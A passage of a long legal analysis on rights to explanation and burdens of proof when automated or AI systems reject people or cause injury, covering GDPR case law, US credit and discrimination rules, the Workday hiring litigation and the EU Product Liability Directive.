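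In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could avoid even that disclosure. It proves mathematically that a committed rule, applied to committed data, gives the announced result, and it reveals neither the rule nor the data. This might work for a lottery, but it was still impractical for language models in 2025. One system that Ong and colleagues cite needed 986 seconds per token for a mid-sized model, so proving a 30-token answer would take about eight hours.

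Even a complete record would not show why the tool refused the applicant. It would contain her gap and her score of 54, but not whether the gap affected the score. This does not matter for complaints about errors such as a misread date or the wrong model version, which are visible in the record itself. To test her complaint, an expert would have to run the tool with and without the gap, and the record makes that possible even after the vendor has changed its model or prompt.

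For the same reason, an employer may prefer not to keep a record as long as the applicant has the burden of proof and no court penalises the employer for the missing evidence.

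## What explanation does the law require?

An employer that kept no record may still have to explain the refusal. In the EU, a company that rejects people automatically must tell them on request how it used their data to reach the result, however complex its software is. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but most American employers don't have to give rejected applicants a reason. The EU rule would help the payroll applicant most, although the employer could perhaps comply with a true explanation that leaves out the gap in her CV.

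### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions whether or not anyone complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

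Article 15(1)(h) also entitles anyone subject to such a decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The applicant's rejection clearly falls under these rules, since nobody looked at it before the email went out. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

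The automatic rejection might be unlawful even if the employer could explain it. The employer would have to show either that the applicant had freely consented or that it needed to reject people automatically in order to hire someone, which is hard to show if a recruiter could have read the applications. Article 22 also forbids basing such decisions on health data, with narrow exceptions. Her CV does not mention her illness, but if the model inferred an illness from the gap and marked her down for it, she could argue that the employer had broken this rule too.

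For years, lawyers disagreed about whether any of this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the dispute. Goodman and Flaxman thought the right existed. Wachter and her colleagues disagreed, because the binding articles concern a system's general logic and only the non-binding preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanations in practice. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell listed the lack of a binding right among the obstacles their proposal was meant to get around.

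### When a score counts as the decision

The first major ruling came from a case in Germany, where a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

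If SCHUFA had been right about that, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had not decided anything. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

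The SCHUFA ruling would matter to the applicant if the employer had a recruiter confirm each rejection and then denied that its decisions were automated. A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in a morning is following the score, so the score itself might count as the automated decision. The best evidence would be a log of how often recruiters had overruled the score.

But the ruling may not make the vendor answerable to her. The GDPR places these duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use someone's data. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its own scoring business. A vendor that only scores CVs on an employer's instructions may not be a controller, in which case the employer would have to get the explanation from the vendor and pass it on.

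### The ten-euro phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good.

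In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining itself properly. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna court's expert recommended that she receive the data used about her, the formula, the points she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same points. The expert also recommended showing her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR required.

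In February 2025 the Court of Justice settled the old dispute by holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

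The judgment rules out two answers an employer is likely to give. The court held that the complexity of a system does not relieve a company of the duty to explain it, so an employer that replies "we cannot say why" is admitting that it has not complied. An employer also cannot withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

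### What the employer would have to write

The applicant should receive a letter that explains what criteria the tool applied, which parts of her CV it used and how a score of 54 became a rejection. If the vendor instructed the model to consider continuous employment, an honest employer would have to mention this in the letter, and she would have some basis for a case. If the vendor asked the model only for "suitable candidates", the employer might describe the criteria just as vaguely, because nobody had written down anything more precise.

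The employer could not safely use the tool's written comment about her as the explanation, because the law requires a description of the principles actually applied, and a model's stated reasons often omit what influenced it. The same objection applies to a LIME formula, which approximates how the model scores CVs similar to hers but played no part in scoring hers. The court did not discuss either kind of explanation, so judges have yet to decide how closely an explanation must match what happened inside a model.

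The court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the employer could choose one about the applicant's payroll experience and leave out the gap. The applicant could reply that this does not help her contest the decision, which is the purpose of the right, but nothing in the judgment lets her choose which fact the employer varies.

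Her ordinary right to a copy of her data may be more useful. The court held that CK could use it to obtain the credit profile that the agency had created about her, not just the facts it had collected. By the same reasoning, the applicant could ask for her score and the tool's comment. If the comment read "long unexplained absence", it would be better evidence than most explanations. She can get it only if the employer or vendor still has it.

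### Newer rights in EU law

People refused credit in the EU now have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies when a lender's assessment of someone's finances involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for a person at the lender to step in, for a clear explanation of the assessment, and for a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

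*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that this right is much easier to invoke than the GDPR's. It is enough that automated processing was "involved", so the borrower does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated or that the lender relied strongly on a score. But the paper finds the content of the right almost as unclear as under the GDPR. A lender could interpret "logic" as anything from a statement that it used AI to the complete set of formulas.

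The AI Act will give a similar right to people affected by other high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. As under the Consumer Credit Directive, the right does not depend on the decision being fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it probably adds little to the GDPR for someone rejected by software without human involvement. It would help an applicant whose employer showed that a recruiter had made a real choice after seeing the score.

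Article 86 does not help her yet. It follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, so for hiring tools it takes practical effect on 2 December 2027. Even then, an employer might argue that an old tool is exempt under the grace period for systems already on the market.

The GDPR itself may become less helpful to people in her position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, separately from the AI Act. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove one of the applicant's better arguments. Companies could also refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might try to use this against someone seeking evidence for a discrimination claim.

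### American lenders must name their reasons

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons or tell the person that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, a lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so it would be unlawful to answer only "You scored 54 and needed 60."

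The official commentary on the regulation also says how a lender can find the main reasons in a scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which he fell furthest short. These methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | His points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
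|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 26 |
| Payment record | 25 | 30 | 36 |

Compared with people who just passed, the man is 8 points short on income and 5 short on payment record, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, he is 6 points short on income and 11 short on payment record, so payment record is the main reason. A lender with two factors would probably list both. But the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so in a model with hundreds of factors the choice of comparison can determine which ones he is told about. Choosing a comparison group for SHAP poses the same problem, except that the regulator has approved both groups here.

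In a May 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, took the position that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it was not the real one. Circulars only interpret the law, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew these circulars. However, they could more easily argue that an approximate explanation is specific enough.

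An American notice has a clear advantage over the GDPR right because the lender must send it even if the applicant hasn't worked out that a machine was involved. But the notice can be very short. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" might be a complete reason. No general federal rule of this kind exists for jobs. If one did, the payroll applicant might receive a letter with the reason "gaps in employment history", which would be enough to start a claim.

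### When the government decides

American public bodies must also respect the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The Houston teachers whose scores came from a secret formula relied on this right in 2017. Their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, and they argued that they could not defend those jobs unless they could check the scores.

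The federal court agreed that a jury could find for the teachers on this point, although it rejected their other constitutional claims. Without access to the equations or source code, they could not find out whether a score was wrong. The judge accepted the school district's argument that the software company was entitled to its trade secrets, but said that if secret algorithms made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. A government body that cannot let people check a score may therefore have to stop using it to dismiss them. In the settlement, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who could not verify them.

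Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin in 2016 when he argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court answered that he could check the facts about himself used in the score, some of which came from his own answers to a questionnaire. Checking them would have revealed a wrong date of birth, but not a factor given too much weight. The court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges of the tool's limits, including that its maker does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Górski reads the case as accepting an unexplained system when the decision has a separate rationale.

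Houston proposed to dismiss teachers largely because of their scores, whereas the Wisconsin judge gave reasons other than the score for the sentence. A public body that wants to keep an opaque tool therefore has an incentive to describe the score as one factor among several, and the person affected has to show that it was decisive.

France took a stricter approach in June 2018, when its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public bodies make more decisions by algorithm. The Council upheld the law on condition that officials control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that they can explain how it handled a person's case to that person, in detail and in terms she can understand. It concluded that public bodies may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

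This ruling would not help the applicant against a private employer. If a French town hall had used the tool to reject her, it could argue that its language model does not revise its own rules, because nobody retrains it while it is scoring CVs. That argument may get around the ban, but to meet the condition, officials would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated her CV, which nobody can currently do for a large language model.

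Public bodies may find such duties harder to meet as they use more AI. According to Caputo, American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes adapting the existing duty to give reasons. Each agency would keep a file on every model it used, recording the model's purpose, test results and versions. If a change to a model was important enough, it would count as a change to the rule the model applied and would need a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their models. A court could learn from the files and audits whether a model generally worked, but someone who believed that it had mishandled her own case would still need evidence about that case.

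### Job applicants in America and Britain

Some American states have started to fill this gap for employment decisions. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required a company that used AI in an unfavourable decision about a job or a loan to tell the person the main reasons, how much the AI had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if possible. Of all these rules, Colorado's came closest to what the payroll applicant needs, because it would have given her the reasons without her having to ask and let her challenge the decision. In 2025 legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it, so the 2024 text shows what such a law could contain, but not necessarily what applicants will get.

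California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover larger businesses whose technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring. An applicant can ask for a plain explanation of how the system processed her data to produce an output about her, and how the company used that output. The company may withhold trade secrets, and the rules, unlike *Dun & Bradstreet*, do not automatically send the dispute to a court. Separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. That data may be more useful to her than the explanation, because an expert could use it to test the tool.

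The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, relaxed Britain's ban on automated decisions but kept most of the safeguards. A British employer no longer needs one of the old exceptions to reject an applicant automatically, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health information. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people in both the UK and the EU keep a right to an explanation. British courts can take account of *Dun & Bradstreet* but do not have to follow it, so a British applicant can be less sure that a vague answer is unlawful.

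### Do the explanations work?

A right to an explanation is useful only if the explanation gives people information they can act on. Górski argues that explanations often fail to do this, creating a "regulatory fiction" in which companies formally comply but people learn nothing useful. In user studies that Górski helped to run, lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. They were used to facts and arguments, but received passages of text that marked the words most relevant to the model's output. These methods were designed mainly for engineers looking for faults, so it is not surprising that they suit lawyers badly.

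Other research reaches similar conclusions. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studied what legal experts and practitioners expect from such methods under the GDPR, and found that the explanations shown to them were hard to understand and lacked information. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explanation methods with legal requirements fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that explanation rights are misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different for one to be translated into the other.

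This evidence counts against particular methods more than against the right itself. *Dun & Bradstreet* does not require SHAP values, and the court's objection to unexplained formulas is very similar to Górski's. A company could comply by saying in ordinary sentences what it asked its tool to look for. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) made the more hopeful argument that a legally useful explanation does not need to reveal how a whole system works. It has to identify what caused the result in one case, so that changing the fact it names would change the result. If an explanation shows that race played an improper part in a decision, the law requires no further information about the model.

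Before 2025, according to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court asked for even less, requiring companies to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases. Such general weights can be misleading about an individual case. Income might account for half of the average score even though one missed payment caused a particular refusal. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, disclosing only these weights looks inadequate, since the person is entitled to an explanation of her own result.

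Górski would require the bank to give a justification instead of a technical account. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that the customer can follow. A Polish judge cannot justify a ruling just by citing an expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. European data protection guidelines support part of this, calling for companies to say what kinds of data they used, why those data are relevant, how they built the profile and how they used it in the decision.

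A justification would give most refused borrowers more than a list of weights does, but it could be worse for the payroll applicant. Górski deliberately separates how a decision came about from the reasons that support it. An employer could write a good justification based on her modest payroll experience, even though the tool would have passed her without the gap. She needs to know what lowered her score, and *Dun & Bradstreet* entitles her to an account of the principles actually applied. Requiring both works better, because the employer then has to say what affected the result before defending it.

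Supporters of the right also value it for reasons beyond the individual case. A position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), calls Article 86 essential for accountability, enforcement and redress. A company that knows it will have to explain its refusals has a reason to check its tool before using it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) suggest treating explanations of credit scores as a public good. A letter might tell one applicant that a gap in employment mattered, but a skilled analyst who collected a thousand such letters could find a pattern that no recipient could see alone.

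Enforcement is the weakest part of these rights. CK won her case over a €10-a-month contract in October 2019, but was still trying to obtain her explanation more than five years later. She also received information that contradicted the refusal, and the Court of Justice had to tell the agency to explain the contradiction. If the payroll applicant's employer sent her a false explanation that fitted the result, she would have no such contradiction to warn her. She would have to notice that something was missing, and then persuade an authority or a court to examine the tool.

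She would therefore do better to ask for specific information than for "the logic involved". She could request her score, the tool's comment, the criteria in the vendor's instructions and the score her CV would have received without the eighteen-month gap. The GDPR supports the first three fairly well. The employer might refuse the last because the right covers the procedure it applied, and the employer never scored the CV without the gap.

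## Who has to prove what when a decision cannot be explained?

If the payroll applicant sues and nobody can say why the tool gave her 54, she normally loses, because whoever brings a claim has to prove it. Some rules change this, mostly through a rebuttable presumption, which means that once the claimant proves certain facts, the court accepts a further fact as true until the other side disproves it. The most helpful rules for claimants cover discrimination and physical injury, so they would not help someone the tool rejected for another bad reason. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that computers work properly.

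Some presumptions shift only the burden of production. The employer must then produce some evidence, but once it does, the applicant must still persuade the court. Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so the employer loses if the court remains unsure. American federal courts treat presumptions in civil cases as the first kind unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

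### A pay system that employees could not check

In the 1980s, the Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company calculated their supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85 per cent more than women on average. The union could not show which supplement caused the difference, or that any particular woman was paid less because of her sex.

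In *Danfoss* (C-109/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system has to prove that it does not discriminate if a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees. An employer that cannot explain its own pay supplements will therefore lose. The court reasoned that employees could not otherwise enforce their right to equal pay.

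EU directives now apply a similar rule to most discrimination at work, including discrimination because of disability, age or ethnic origin. The claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place. The employer must then prove that there was no discrimination. The same rule covers loans and other services when the complaint is about sex or ethnic origin. EU law has no equivalent for a disabled person who is refused a loan, although national law may.

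This rule moves the burden of persuasion to the employer, but the applicant might still lose. In the earlier example, the judge saw a 40 per cent chance that her illness had counted against her, and therefore a 60 per cent chance that it had played no part. That could be enough for the employer to win even though it bears the burden of proof. The rule helps her most when the employer can say only "We cannot say why". British tribunals, which apply a similar rule, normally expect strong evidence from the employer at this stage because it usually holds the facts.

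Reaching that stage is harder for her because she has no figures on 157 other applicants. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, had the same difficulty. In 2006 she applied twice for a software job at a German company. The company did not dispute that her expertise matched the advertisement, but it rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired.

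The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) that EU equality law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to find out whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a national court could treat the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that justify presuming discrimination. It could also consider the applicant's qualifications and the employer's failure to interview her.

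An employer's silence may count for little without such facts. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 IT jobs with his employer. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the people who had rejected him. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal was free to draw no conclusion from their absence, and that he had not proved enough to shift the burden of proof to Royal Mail.

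The payroll applicant is in a somewhat better position than Meister, because data protection law entitles her to an explanation. If she obtained a comment reading "long unexplained absence", she would also have evidence that the tool had detected the gap. But she would still have to connect the gap to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has held that illness alone does not count as one, although a condition that limits someone's working life for a long time can be a disability. Eighteen months of serious illness might qualify, but the employer might answer that she had recovered before she applied.

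She could also claim indirect discrimination, by arguing that marking people down for gaps disadvantages disabled applicants. The employer would then have to show that the practice served a legitimate aim and was necessary, which it can hardly do if it does not know what its tool rewards.

### American law on unequal effects

American law has a comparable rule for disparate impact, where an employment practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article on AI hiring, explains how the burden of proof shifts. The claimant identifies a specific practice and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs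 with less effect on the group.

Claimants can make this argument without explaining any individual refusal. If a tool passed 30 per cent of Black applicants and 45 per cent of white ones, and the numbers were large enough to rule out chance, the employer would have to justify the tool. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, normally requires claimants to show which part of a hiring process causes the difference. But if they prove that the parts cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A vendor that says no one can disentangle its model may therefore make the claimants' case easier to prove.

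The Americans with Disabilities Act fits the payroll applicant's case better. It prohibits selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability" unless the employer can justify them, so she might not need group statistics. It also protects people with a record of disability, which would answer the objection that she had recovered.

For intentional discrimination, the presumption is weaker. A qualified applicant from a protected group can raise it by showing that the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a reasonably specific lawful reason, but does not have to prove it. Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), an employer that stays silent loses if the court believes her evidence. An employer that cannot say why it rejected her might therefore lose, though stating that it rejected everyone who scored below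 60 might be enough to put the burden back on her.

One American rule also addresses the problem of proving which refusals bias caused. In the earlier example, the gap caused at least 150 of 550 refusals, but no individual could show that hers was among them. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once claimants prove a pattern of intentional discrimination, the employer must show that it had a lawful reason for refusing each member of the group. Under that rule, all 550 refusals would be presumed discriminatory, and an employer without records could rebut few of the claims. But the claimants would first have to prove intent, and statistics from reruns cannot prove it alone.

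Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to stop using the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on applying the law to hiring software. That September it moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The statutes have not changed, so private claimants can still sue, but they must find and pay for the evidence themselves.

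### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading private case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that some rejections arrived outside business hours, within an hour of his application.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. The number and speed of the rejections, together with his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, made it plausible that software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. A claimant only has to make plausible allegations at this stage, so the ruling did not shift the burden of proof. But it showed that someone who cannot examine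 how a tool works can use the pattern of its rejections to get a case started. The payroll applicant has only one overnight rejection, which suggests that a machine made the decision but does not show why.

Judge Lin also let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth attributes this ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the agency theory, each employer could blame the software, and Workday could reply that it employed none of the applicants.

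In May 2026, a magistrate judge largely refused the claimants' requests for evidence. Workday did not have to disclose the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. It also did not have to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because it had no legal right to demand it from them. Some outside organisations the claimants had subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce documents on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools and the documents might show what it knew about the tools' effects.

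The following month, a California federal court allowed an argument very close to the payroll applicant's. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Jill Hughes may pursue her allegation that hiring tools infer ill health from signs such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". The court also let claims under California law proceed, and held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were liable.

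Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that it relied on two appeals courts that had held the same. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the claimants want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Workday also points out that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because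 the data the claimants had obtained did not include it.

Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most applications to any employer fail. To show that the features made no difference, Workday would need to compare how often similar applicants of different ages succeeded with the features on and off.

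The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each person will have to sue separately, and few could afford an expert to test the software. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that, according to experts, there are few such lawsuits partly because applicants do not know that an employer used AI.

Some states are acting where federal agencies have withdrawn. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Going by this description, an employer there can no longer defend itself by saying that the software made the decision, but the claimant still has to prove discrimination.

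### When software injures someone

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, has the most detailed rules for claimants who cannot explain what a machine did. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). The directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

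In an invented case, a man wears an insulin pump that sets his doses with a neural network. One night it gives him four times his usual dose and he has a seizure. The maker says it cannot reproduce the dose and that nobody can tell why the network set it.

Under Article 9, he must first make his claim plausible with facts and evidence, such as hospital records and the empty insulin cartridge. The court must then order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. The maker can also ask the court to order him to disclose evidence.

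Article 10 then gives him five ways to benefit from a presumption.

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
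| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A quadruple dose in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction, and a seizure is a typical result of too much insulin, so the man might win without anyone explaining the network. If the dose had been only slightly high and he had also skipped dinner, he would probably need the last presumption in the table. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of the technical complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and mentions cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

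The claimant would still have to show that a defect or causal link was "likely", a word the directive does not define. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts likelihood would help a German claimant considerably. In Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more probable than not, the rule might add little, unless courts interpret "likely" as a lower standard.

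The presumption for undisclosed evidence also has a gap, because it applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and a maker that deleted its logs before anyone complained may have nothing to disclose. The second presumption partly fills this gap. According to the preamble, a product breaches mandatory safety rules if the law requires it to have the means to log its operation and it lacks them. But the AI Act's logging duties do not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, and even then a maker could lawfully delete its logs after six months.

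The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the pump delivered a normal dose and that the man had injected more insulin himself. This is difficult for a maker that really does not know what happened. It could try a separate defence by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone, not just the maker, to discover the defect, but some countries exclude this defence.

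The directive also allows the maker of a defective component to be held liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid that liability. A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software or updates that it still controlled.

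EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so someone injured in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

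National versions of the directive may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". This would help claimants there, but the directive does not expressly allow it, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

None of this helps most people when an AI system refuses them something. The directive covers only injury and damage to property or data, not a lost job, a refused loan or a wrongly cancelled benefit. It also doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for its user, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If the rejection had made the payroll applicant clinically depressed, she could try to claim for psychological harm. But she would have to argue that a screening tool that unfairly rejects people is unsafe in the directive's sense, and no court has decided that.

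### The directive that the EU withdrew

Another proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have covered some of these refusals. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and would have let each country decide which kinds of harm its courts compensate, so it could have applied to discrimination as well as injury. The Commission gave the example of someone who suffered discrimination in a recruitment process that used AI.

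The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company did not comply, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

Another presumption concerned causation. The applicant would have had to prove that the vendor failed to run legally required tests of its tool on people with career breaks, that this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced her score, and that the score led to her loss. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the score. She would not have had to trace the effect of the missing tests through the model, which nobody can currently do.

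Under the proposal, the claimant still had to prove a fault, unless the company had withheld evidence. For a high-risk system, the company could avoid the presumption of causation by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult. The company could also rebut the presumption.

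The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not give the payroll applicant a right to compensation or set out who has to prove what if she sues for it.

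### Evidence from other products and from accidents

Older rules let courts draw inferences from the circumstances when nobody can examine the cause directly. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015), the manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and drain the battery early. It recommended replacing the devices, and German health insurers sued to recover the cost of two patients' implants. Nobody had shown that either patient's pacemaker had the fault.

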